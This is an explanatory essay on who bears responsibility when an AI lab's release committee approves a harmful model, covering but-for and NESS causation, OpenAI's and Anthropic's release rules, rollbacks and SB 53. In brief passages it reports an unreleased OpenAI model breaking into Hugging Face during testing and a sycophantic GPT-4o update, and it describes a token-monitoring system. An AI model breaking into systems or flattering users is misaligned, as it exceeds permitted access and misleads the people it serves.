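# Individual responsibility when an AI lab's release committee approves a harmful model

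## What is the problem when a committee approves a harmful model?

At companies that build the most capable AI models, groups of people decide whether to release or withdraw a model. If a released model causes serious harm, courts and the public may want to know which of those people should be held responsible. Courts usually decide this by looking at what one person did and what resulted from it. That method is hard to apply to group decisions because each member can often truthfully say that the group would have made the same decision without them.

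A release committee is any body inside an AI lab that approves, or advises on, releasing or withdrawing a model. Suppose one has five members, A, B, C, D and E, and decides by majority vote. A, B, C and D vote to release a new model, and E votes against. The lab releases it, and it contributes to several deaths. When investigators question A, A points out that the motion would have passed anyway with the votes of B, C and D. B, C and D each make the same argument about their own vote. All four are right, but if that is a defence, nobody who voted for the release is responsible for the deaths.

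The plea that the motion would have passed anyway depends on the size of the majority. If D had sided with E, the motion would have passed by three votes to two. A, B and C would each have held a pivotal vote, meaning one that would have changed the decision if cast the other way, and none of them could have made this plea. With D on their side, the motion has one more vote than it needs, a surplus that lawyers and philosophers call overdetermination. Oddly, D's support gives A, B and C an excuse they would otherwise have lacked, even though it makes the release no more harmful.

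People already allege harms of this kind in court. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reported that 30 of the suits were new and concerned the company's alleged role in the Tumbler Ridge school massacre. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which acts for plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging negligence that led to a 15-year-old's death and harmed other people's mental health. These are allegations against the company, and they do not yet show which of its staff approved what.

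### Labs, releases and rollbacks

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current models can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier systems more loosely, as general-purpose systems capable of a wide range of tasks. California's statute SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a measurable threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun training such a model.

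Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the lab. SB 53 defines "deploy" similarly, but excludes access that a developer gives a third party mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Sending a model to outside testers is therefore not a release, and neither is letting the lab's own staff use it. Ziosi and colleagues treat deployment decisions as part of risk evaluation, the stage at which an organisation compares a risk with criteria it set beforehand and decides whether to accept it. On that view, A to D judged a risk to other people acceptable when they approved the model.

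A release committee often has more options than approving or rejecting a model. In a staged release, the lab widens access step by step or releases weaker versions before stronger ones. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane studied an early case, in which OpenAI gradually released more capable versions of its language model GPT-2. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists other options short of full release, including giving vetted researchers access and hosting the model on the developer's own service while the developer evaluates a wider release. A committee may therefore vote several times on one model, with a different majority each time, and an investigator then has to work out which vote allowed the harm.

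A rollback withdraws a released model or replaces it with an earlier version. It works only while the lab still controls the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, anyone may have a copy, and the same framework treats such a release as irreversible. For an open-weight model, the release vote is therefore the committee's last chance to prevent the harm. Members who release a hosted model can still withdraw it, and because they can, they may have a duty to do so.

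OpenAI went through both steps with an update to its model GPT-4o in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but test results and trial users' reactions were good. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. It launched the update, rolled it back, and later described the launch as "the wrong call". But in September 2026 the company chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A release committee can refuse, so A cannot easily argue that the release was bound to happen however the committee voted.

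### From the vote to the decision, and from the decision to the harm

To hold A responsible for causing the deaths, a prosecutor has to show that A's vote caused the committee's decision and that the decision caused the deaths. *Die Kausalität bei Gremienbeschlüssen* (Narjes 2019), a German article on causation in committee votes, applies this two-step test to many kinds of bodies, from the boards of sports clubs to the supervisory boards of listed companies.

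Who has a defence depends on whether the missing causal connection is between the decision and the deaths or between a member's vote and the decision. If the victims would have died whatever the lab released, the decision did not cause the deaths, and the whole committee and the company have a defence. If A's vote made no difference to the decision, A has a defence, but the decision is still a cause of the deaths. A to D each argue only that their own vote made no difference to the decision, so they can concede that the release killed people.

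Linking the committee's decision to the harm is also difficult. Committees seldom carry out their own resolutions. Narjes notes that a subordinate usually does, and that the question about votes arises only if the subordinate's act caused the harm. At a lab, engineers put the model online, another company may build it into a product, and a user types the request that leads to a death. A defendant may argue that the user, or the model itself, broke the chain of causation. Occasionally a prosecutor need not prove this link, because the resolution is itself the result that the statute forbids. Narjes gives the example of German company law, under which a board's approval of a report containing false statements is enough. In the five-member example, the release did contribute to the deaths, so only the votes are in dispute.

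### Senses of "responsible"

People who ask who was responsible for the deaths may mean several things. A person is causally responsible if their conduct helped cause the deaths, morally responsible if they deserve blame for them, and legally responsible if a court may punish them or order them to pay. Role responsibility consists of the tasks a person must carry out because of their position, whether or not anything goes wrong.

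Microsoft's safety framework, its published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding on releases, gives an example of role responsibility. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its rule that the executive officers in charge of AI governance, "or their delegates", make the final decision on a recommendation to deploy. The assessment gives Microsoft 75 per cent for defining who owns each risk, but notes that the framework is no more specific than that. The officers have this duty before any model has harmed anyone. Whether they deserve blame for a particular death is a separate question, and the passage does not identify which officer or delegate to ask about it.

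In ordinary life, too, someone can be responsible in one sense but not another. A driver who hits a child who ran into the road without warning has caused the injury but may deserve no blame. An employer may owe compensation for an employee's carelessness even if its managers did everything properly. If a colleague gave committee member B falsified test results, B's vote may have helped cause the deaths even though the colleague is to blame. A's plea answers a charge of causal responsibility. It rules out blame and punishment only if they require that A caused the harm. Philosophers disagree about whether blame requires this, in a debate they call the problem of many hands.

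Blame for past decisions also differs from duties to act in the future. Once the lab learns of the first death, every member who can put a rollback on the agenda may have a duty to do so, including E, who opposed the release. A member who voted yes on good evidence may not be to blame for the release but may still deserve blame a week later for failing to act on the reports.

### What a crime requires, and how civil liability differs

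Kaiserman explains in *Against Accomplice Liability* that most crimes in most legal systems require a guilty act and a guilty mind. Murder in English law, for example, requires an unlawful killing and an intention to kill or to inflict grievous bodily harm. Where the offence includes a result, such as a death, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant's conduct caused it. In the committee's case, the prosecutor must therefore prove an act, causation and fault, all against the same person.

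A to D each voted yes, so the act is easy to identify. It is harder when a member merely failed to do something, such as propose a rollback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, which covers the law of the English-speaking countries, gives the general rule that people are not liable for failing to prevent a harm, even if they could have, unless they had a duty to act. Such a duty can come from a status, such as being the victim's parent, from having undertaken to look after someone, or from having created the danger.

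Fault is the state of mind or the carelessness that the offence requires. It ranges from intention, through recklessness (knowing of a serious risk and taking it without good reason), to negligence (failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken). Members of a release committee rarely want anyone to die, so a realistic charge would rest on recklessness or negligence. Fault is also personal, so members whose votes counted equally may not be equally at fault. One member may have read the testers' warning and dismissed it, while another never received it.

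Civil liability serves a different purpose, which is to compensate the victims or their families. They usually have to show only that their case is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Negligence is often enough, and under strict liability a claimant need not prove fault at all. According to the Encyclopedia, when several wrongdoers together cause one harm, each is liable for all of it, which lawyers call joint and several liability. If a court found A to D liable on that basis, a family could collect the full sum from A and leave A to recover shares from the others. But a civil claimant normally has to prove causation too, and judges in civil and criminal cases start from the same test of it, so moving the case to a civil court does not by itself defeat A's plea.

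### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an act is a cause of a result if the result would not have happened without it. The Hawaii Revised Statutes, in *Causal relationship between conduct and result* (1972), define a cause this way, as earlier conduct "but for which the result in question would not have occurred". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the test's appeal to a concern with whether the defendant made a difference to the outcome. A court must also find that the conduct was a proximate cause, one connected closely enough with the harm for liability to be appropriate. In the English case of Blaue, the defendant stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds and died. Whether the stabbing legally caused her death is a question of proximate cause.

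A to D never reach that second stage. Without A's vote, the motion still passes with the votes of B, C and D, the lab still releases the model, and the deaths still follow, so A's vote is not a cause of them. The same reasoning applies to B, C and D, so under this test none of the four is responsible for the deaths.

This is hard to accept, since the committee's decision did cause the deaths and consisted only of its members' votes. Narjes reports that German lawyers generally agree that the but-for formula leads to absurdity when a motion has surplus votes, and knows of only one author who even considers that surplus votes might not be causes. Lawyers still dispute which other test of causation, if any, should replace the formula. The commentary to the Hawaii statute treats the but-for test as easy and locates the real difficulty of causation in deciding when to spare defendants who did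 not intend or foresee the result. In a committee case, the but-for test is already difficult to apply.

The causation test does not consider fault. A could know that the model was dangerous, vote to approve it in order to meet a launch date, and still not count as a cause of the harm. A defence based on causation therefore appeals to a defendant whose conduct looks bad in every other respect.

### Why a fine on the company leaves the question open

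One response is to penalise the lab rather than the committee members, as SB 53 does. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The violations are failing to publish or send required documents, making false or misleading statements about risk, failing to report a serious incident, and failing to follow the developer's own safety framework. A death is not itself a violation, so a lab that fully followed its framework but misjudged the risk would owe nothing under this provision. For a lab that did break the rules, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

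A larger fine would still not settle whether the committee's members are responsible. To impose one, a court has to find that the company broke a rule, but not how A voted, what A had read, or whether B knew less. The company pays, its shareholders bear the cost, and A to D may go on to vote on the next model. Holding only the company liable has some advantages. A bereaved family that wants compensation is better off with a defendant that has the money, and a company that fears large penalties has reason to discipline its own committee. But this leaves the company to judge its own decision-makers, and it may have approved of the launch date as much as they did.

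Prosecutors and plaintiffs can pursue the company and the individual separately. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that Florida's ten-count consumer-protection suit seeks to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable alongside the company. Narjes wrote in 2019 that managers' personal responsibility was a more pressing matter in Germany because German law did not punish companies as such, apart from a regulatory fine and the confiscation of profits.

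*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that labs should be able to name the person or body that owned the decision behind any harmful deployment, and that "the organisation" is not an acceptable answer. The paper separates answerability, which a record of the decision provides, from accountability, which exists only if the explanation can lead to a consequence such as a correction or a sanction. A fine is a consequence, but a company can be fined without any committee member having explained their vote. Naming someone is meant to prevent a committee from obscuring who is responsible for a decision, though the paper adds that the named person should not have to bear responsibility for the whole institution's failure.

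## Who decides on releases and rollbacks at the frontier labs?

An investigator has to know how a lab makes release decisions to name the person who owned one. Under OpenAI's published rules for approving models, a group gives advice and one person decides. Under Anthropic's, two people must approve, and in some cases two further bodies must approve as well. Neither company's rules describe a release committee that decides by majority vote, as the committee of A to E does.

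Bodies that take part in release decisions fall into four types:

- **Majority vote.** Each member has one vote and the larger side wins.
- **Advice to a single decider.** A group studies the risk and makes a recommendation, which one person may accept or reject.
- **Several required approvals.** The release goes ahead only if every named person or body agrees.
- **Oversight after the fact.** A body learns of a decision once someone else has made it, and may be able to criticise or reverse it.

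Whether people can plead that their own choice made no difference depends on how the lab makes the decision and what role they had in it. They can argue that a release had more votes than it needed only if it was put to a vote. If a release needs several approvals, any one refusal would stop it, so everyone who approved made a difference. A single decider does too. Advisers can argue that the decider could have ignored them, but whether the law accepts this is a separate question. Overseers can argue that the decision came before they heard of it, though this helps them less if they had the power to reverse it.

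### OpenAI: one person decides on a group's advice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the path from testing to release. Staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, receives the report and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a novice to make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for deeper testing, such as laboratory studies.

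For a model that crosses a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

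Appendix B gives the group little independence. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as the company puts it. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the framework has no rule for counting votes.

Suppose this group consisted of A, B, C, D and E, with A as chair. A could apparently recommend release even if the other four objected. If B agreed with A, B could not sensibly argue that the motion would have passed anyway, because there was no motion. B could say that the recommendation was A's to make, and A could say that the chief executive was free to reject it. The chief executive has no similar argument, because the framework requires leadership to approve any release. A chief executive would more likely claim to have relied on expert advice, which is an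 argument about fault, not causation. If the chief executive had designated someone else to decide, an investigator would first have to find out who, because the framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing that person's name.

The group does more than advise on a few earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how a severe harm could happen, and it makes the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. If the group wrongly decided that a model was not covered, leadership might never receive a recommendation about that model, and the members could not easily say they had only given advice. They might reply that Appendix B reserves "all final decisions" to leadership. The framework does not explain how the two provisions fit together.

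Microsoft's rule leaves the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. This looks similar to OpenAI's rule, but the plural "officers" makes it less clear whether one person could decide alone.

### What changed at OpenAI in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws on frontier AI. Section 6, on responsibility for risk management, assigns compliance with California's SB 53 to OpenAI OpCo LLC. It assigns compliance with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. The section names no individual and refers readers to Appendix B of the older framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

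Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but doesn't say who approves it. The company does list seven posts and bodies that may propose amendments to the document, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness.

SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and OpenAI has designated its May 2026 document as that framework. The older Preparedness Framework, which does assign decisions to particular posts, is the company's own policy. OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the newer document. If leadership ignored the procedure in Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, a court might have to decide whether the reference in section 6 of the May 2026 document makes that procedure enforceable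 under the statute.

On 18 August OpenAI announced tighter controls. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes them to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and that the company would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. The most concrete change was a monitoring system that checks every token (a small unit of text) a model processes. The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its more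 capable models.

These measures affect how staff watch a model. They do not by themselves change who approves its release, but they show that decisions can matter long before anyone considers a launch. No such monitoring was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. That explanation attributes the estimate to the company rather than to the people who made or accepted it.

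OpenAI kept using the existing thresholds while it worked on new rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to receive that rating. The framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the announcement presents the conclusion as the company's: "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". At the end of the month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run. The company was still working on a framework to turn this proposal into rules.

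OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate controls for research, internal use and external release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Each added review is another chance to stop a dangerous model, but it also makes it harder to work out afterwards which approval mattered, because a person who passed the model for internal use may have expected a colleague to examine it again before release.

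Who does the underlying work is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded in July the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The Preparedness Framework does not settle who does the work, because it does not name the team that compiles the Capabilities Report. If the chief executive or a member of the advisory group later claimed to have relied on such a report, an investigator would need to know who wrote it and whether they had the staff and time to do it properly.

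### Anthropic: two approvals, and sometimes four

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires several approvals. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly released models and some that only its staff use. The report must also explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks.

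Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for implementing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of the company's management and investors.

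If both people must approve, either could have stopped the release, so neither can use A's plea. But the approval procedure does not specify what happens if they disagree. If the chief executive could overrule the officer, the officer's approval would only be advice, and Anthropic's arrangement would be much closer to OpenAI's.

Approving a Risk Report is also separate from approving a particular model. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, although it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy lists approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions" among the officer's duties, but does not state whether the chief executive must also approve each one. For a model released between two reports, the policy therefore connects the officer to the decision more clearly than anyone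 else.

Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report too, but only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a lab's models are relatively less dangerous given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. It resembles A's plea, except that here a whole company is claiming that the danger would exist with or without it.

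OpenAI accepts a version of the same argument. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, but the conditions do not include board approval.

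Anthropic's stricter procedure has two weaknesses as a way of assigning responsibility. First, someone has to judge whether marginal risk played a "major role", and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may therefore be able to decide whether the board and the Trust get a veto. Second, the board and the Trust are both groups, and the policy gives no voting rule for either. If the board approved a report by seven votes to two, the board as a whole would be pivotal, but each of the seven directors could still say that the other six votes were enough.

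Anthropic's leaders have recently shown that they can hold models back. In November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. Earlier in the year Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the size of AI's risks depends largely on what its developers, and the societies governing it, decide to do. A chief executive who has written this would find it difficult to argue that a harmful release had been outside anyone's control.

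### Oversight after the decision

At OpenAI, the board of directors acts mainly after leadership has made a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's framework does not require the committee to examine every release, so directors may know nothing about a particular model until it has caused harm. The argument would then be about whether they should have asked about it.

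At Anthropic, the board and the Trust are ordinarily overseers of this kind, since the chief executive and the officer have already approved the Risk Report. The Trust's role grew in April, when the company gave it the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic names its trustees publicly. In July, for instance, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and said that trustees hold no equity in the company.

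Outside reviewers have no vote or veto. Anthropic must arrange an outside review, public or private, whenever the Trust requests one. Otherwise, it must do so only if a report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the published version omits information readers need to judge the conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company hopes eventually to complete the outside review before the board and the Trust carry out theirs.

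METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026, after Anthropic's report came out in August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not have stopped Anthropic from using the models. A review like this could still matter in a later case, because it would show that the approvers had received a warning before they approved the next model.

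One of the reviewers for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the company's own AI model, Claude. It reviewed the assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Nobody can prosecute Claude for a careless review, so if the approvers relied on one, the question would be whether that was reasonable.

### Who can order a rollback?

The companies are much less specific about withdrawing a model than about releasing one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no separate procedure for a rollback. The company commits to checking any reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. If a severe risk develops quickly, the advisory group can handle it on a fast track, and its chair is supposed to coordinate an immediate response with leadership. The board's power to reverse decisions presumably extends to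 releases.

The OpenAI framework of May 2026 also states that response teams investigate safety incidents and contain them if necessary. It does not specify whether those teams can take a model offline themselves or must ask someone more senior. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer have authority over deployment plans. That authority would presumably extend to withdrawing a model, but the approval procedure deals with plans to deploy one.

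This gap matters if prosecutors accuse someone of failing to act. Someone who lacks the authority to withdraw a model can hardly be at fault for leaving it online, though they may be at fault for failing to alert a person who has that authority. Without a published rule, an investigator would have to reconstruct each person's authority from internal documents and what staff did in earlier incidents.

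### Harms that the frameworks do not cover

Most of these procedures concern disasters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's May 2026 framework sets a lower threshold, which includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

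The several deaths in the five-member example fall below OpenAI's figures, as does the death of one teenager that led to a lawsuit. The Safety Advisory Group would still review a new frontier model before its release, but only for its abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research. It might correctly conclude that the model could not help anyone build a weapon, and that model might still encourage a user to commit suicide. OpenAI notes that other parts of its safety work address less severe harms, but the framework does not identify who decides whether those risks are acceptable. The framework covers small updates if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but the flattery in the GPT-4o update was not obviously such an increase.

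An adviser who approved the model under the Preparedness Framework could therefore say that assessing this harm was not the group's job. A bereaved family may be able to learn from the published procedure who assessed the risk of a biological attack, but not who accepted the risk that killed their relative.

### Members, voting rules and records

Neither company fully lists its decision-makers in its framework. Job titles are easier to find than names, and voting rules are missing even for bodies that probably vote.

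| Body | Role in an ordinary release | Named members in the framework? | Voting rule in the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Advises | No | None; the chair decides |
| OpenAI: leadership | Decides | No; the chief executive or a designated person | Not needed for one person |
| OpenAI: board and its Safety and Security Committee | Oversee; the board can reverse | No | None |
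| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve | No; posts only | None; no rule for disagreement |
| Anthropic: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receive the decision; must approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role | No | None |

If nobody wrote down what each person knew and recommended at the time, that is harder to establish later than who was involved. Anyone can find out who runs OpenAI or Anthropic, and a court can order a company to identify the members of an internal group.

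OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that the Safety Advisory Group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. For major releases, the company also publishes its reasons, which it may shorten or redact. These commitments do not require OpenAI to record how individual members differed. If E objected and the chair recommended release, the record might contain only the group's recommendation, and E would need other evidence of the objection.

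Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and discloses where it has cut the public version. It does not commit to publishing minutes. The most useful evidence about individuals is probably the internal feedback, in which colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence before the report is final. The chief executive and the officer receive that feedback with the report, so an investigator who obtained it could see which warnings they had received when they gave their approval.

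## Can a vote be a cause when the motion would have passed without it?

A's plea that the motion would have passed anyway concerns causation, so even a full record of what A knew would not defeat it. Whether the plea succeeds depends on which test of causation a court applies. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several alternatives to the but-for test, and German criminal lawyers in particular have tested them on committee votes. Suppose the committee needs at least three yes-votes out of five to release a model, and all five members vote yes at the same moment.

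### The but-for test and the size of the majority

If a five-member committee approves a release 3–2, each yes-vote is a but-for cause, because the motion would have failed without it. At 4–1 or 5–0, no single yes-vote is. *Overdetermined Atrocities* (Stewart 2012) gives the example of a 15-member company board that votes to assist the crimes of apartheid. At 8–7, every director in the majority made a difference to what followed. At 9–6, no single director did, even though more of them supported the crimes.

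Whether a committee member is a but-for cause depends on the voting rule as much as the count. If releasing a model requires a unanimous vote, a 5–0 vote makes every member a but-for cause. Under majority rule, the same vote makes none of them a but-for cause, even though the same people die.

The test also has strange results outside committee votes. *Der Erfolg und seine kausale Erklärung im Strafrecht* (Puppe 1980) begins with a murderer's execution at which the victim's father pushes the hangman aside and opens the trapdoor himself. The murderer would have died anyway, but few people would deny that the father killed him. Ingeborg Puppe, a German professor of criminal law, uses the case to show that people can be very sure of a causal judgement that contradicts the accepted definition of a cause.

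Stewart's main illustration of overdetermination is a firing squad, in which eight soldiers shoot a prisoner at once and each can say that the other seven bullets would have been enough. The comparison with a committee is imperfect because any one of the bullets would have killed the prisoner, whereas A's vote could not have passed the motion by itself. Narjes points out that a 4–1 decision, in which no single yes-vote is sufficient or necessary, fits neither of the categories that German lawyers use for multiple causes. In "alternative" causation, each act is sufficient alone, as with the bullets. In "cumulative" causation, the result requires all the acts together, as with the three yes-votes in a 3–2 decision.

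### Attempts to repair the but-for test

One way to keep the but-for test is to apply it to several votes together. According to Narjes, several German textbooks treat acts as causes if removing any one of them would not have prevented the result, but removing all of them would have. The motion would still pass without A's vote but would fail without the votes of A, B, C and D, so all four votes are causes.

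The difficulty is choosing which votes to group together. Narjes groups A, B and C with E, who voted against. The motion would still pass if any one of these four votes were removed, but it would fail if all four were, because only D's vote would remain. By the textbook formula, then, E's vote against the release helped cause it. A lawyer can avoid this absurdity by leaving E out of the group, but only by assuming beforehand that yes-votes are causes and no-votes are not, which the formula was supposed to establish.

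Other lawyers describe the result more precisely, in what German courts call its "concrete form". The committee approved the release by four votes to one. If A had voted no, it would still have approved the release, but by three votes to two, so A's vote is a but-for cause of the 4–1 result. But if E had voted yes, the count would have been 5–0, so E's vote against the release is just as much a cause of that result. Narjes adds that a court has to explain the result named in the offence. In a homicide case this is a death, and the model's users die in the same way whatever the margin.

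Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, makes a similar objection to more detailed descriptions of a crime. Suppose someone gives a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one. Without the gift, there would have been no murder by a man in a red shirt, but the gift did nothing to bring about the death. The size of a majority can matter more than the colour of a shirt. If the lab's chief executive would have delayed the launch after a 3–2 vote, A's vote did affect what happened. But in that case the vote passes the ordinary but-for test, and the test needs no repair.

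Another proposal is to count a vote as a cause if it raised the risk of harm. Suppose that, before the vote, each of the other four members is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. When A votes yes, the motion passes if at least two of the others do too, which has a probability of 11/16, or about 69 per cent. When A votes no, it passes only if at least three of the others vote yes, which has a probability of 5/16, or about 31 per cent. A's yes-vote therefore raises the chance of a release by 6/16, which is the chance that the others split two against two and leave the decision to A.

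They in fact split three to one, and the motion would have passed whatever A did. The proposal works only if the court relies on the estimate from before the vote and ignores what it has learned since. Narjes reports that critics think courts would turn offences of harm into offences of endangerment if they accepted a raised risk in place of a cause. An offence of harm punishes a person for causing a death, while an offence of endangerment punishes them for creating a danger, whether or not anyone dies. Critics think courts have no authority from the legislature to make that change. Courts would also convict people despite doubt about whether they caused the harm, when the defendant should have the benefit of that doubt.

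Kutz discusses an 1894 American case in which a court reasoned about risk in this way. A judge named Tally knew that his brothers-in-law wanted to kill a man, and told a telegraph operator not to deliver a message warning the victim. The court considered it enough that Tally had deprived the victim of "a single chance of life", even if the victim might not have used it. Kutz agrees that Tally was an accomplice but thinks the court stretched the idea of causation too far. If the killers would have succeeded anyway, the death did not depend on the undelivered telegram.

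### The NESS test

Each of these repairs assumes that a result must in some way depend on its cause. The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, named by the American legal scholar Richard Wright, drops the requirement that the result as a whole depend on each cause. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result.

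Puppe, in *Zum gegenwärtigen Stand der Lehre von der Verursachung im Recht*, traces the idea to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). Hart and Honoré saw that a single act is never sufficient to produce a result. A dropped match starts a fire only if there is oxygen and something to burn. They concluded that a cause need only be a necessary part of a sufficient combination, even if another combination would have produced the same result. According to Puppe, they did not apply this insight consistently, and Honoré returned to the but-for test in more complicated cases.

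The philosopher J. L. Mackie made the idea famous in 1965 as the INUS condition, an "insufficient but nonredundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition". Puppe thinks Mackie gets too much credit, because he did not acknowledge Hart and Honoré and accepted the INUS condition only for general claims about kinds of events, such as "short circuits cause fires". For a single event, which is what a court has to judge, he preferred the but-for test. Puppe developed her own version in 1980 without knowing of Hart and Honoré's solution.

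Her version has two requirements that are important for votes. First, a set of conditions is sufficient only if a general law, either a law of nature or a reliable rule of experience, connects it with the result. Second, the set must be minimal, meaning that removing any element would leave the result no longer guaranteed. All five votes in the example, including E's, also guarantee that the motion passes. But no single vote is necessary in a set with more votes than the motion needs, so one has to reduce the set before asking which of its elements are necessary.

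For the release committee, the general rule is that a motion passes if at least three of the five members vote for it. The 4–1 vote contains four minimal sufficient sets:

- the votes of A, B and C
- the votes of A, B and D
- the votes of A, C and D
- the votes of B, C and D

A, B and C all voted yes, and three yes-votes guarantee that the motion passes, so the set ABC is sufficient. Without A's vote, the set would contain only B's and C's, and two votes are not enough to guarantee that the motion passes. A's vote is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and so a cause. The same reasoning makes B's and C's votes causes. D's vote is a cause too, because it is necessary in the sufficient set ABD.

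E's vote is not a cause, because it is not a necessary element of any set of votes that guarantees a majority. The votes of A, D and E include only two in favour, so they do not guarantee one. The votes of A, B, C and E do, but so do those of A, B and C without E's.

A argued that the votes of B, C and D were enough to pass the motion. This is true, but under the NESS test it is no longer a defence, because it shows only that a second set of votes was sufficient. The table compares the two tests for different votes.

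| Votes needed and result | But-for causes | Minimal sufficient sets | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three needed, 3–2 | All three yes-votes | 1 | All three yes-votes |
| Three needed, 4–1 | None | 4 | All four yes-votes |
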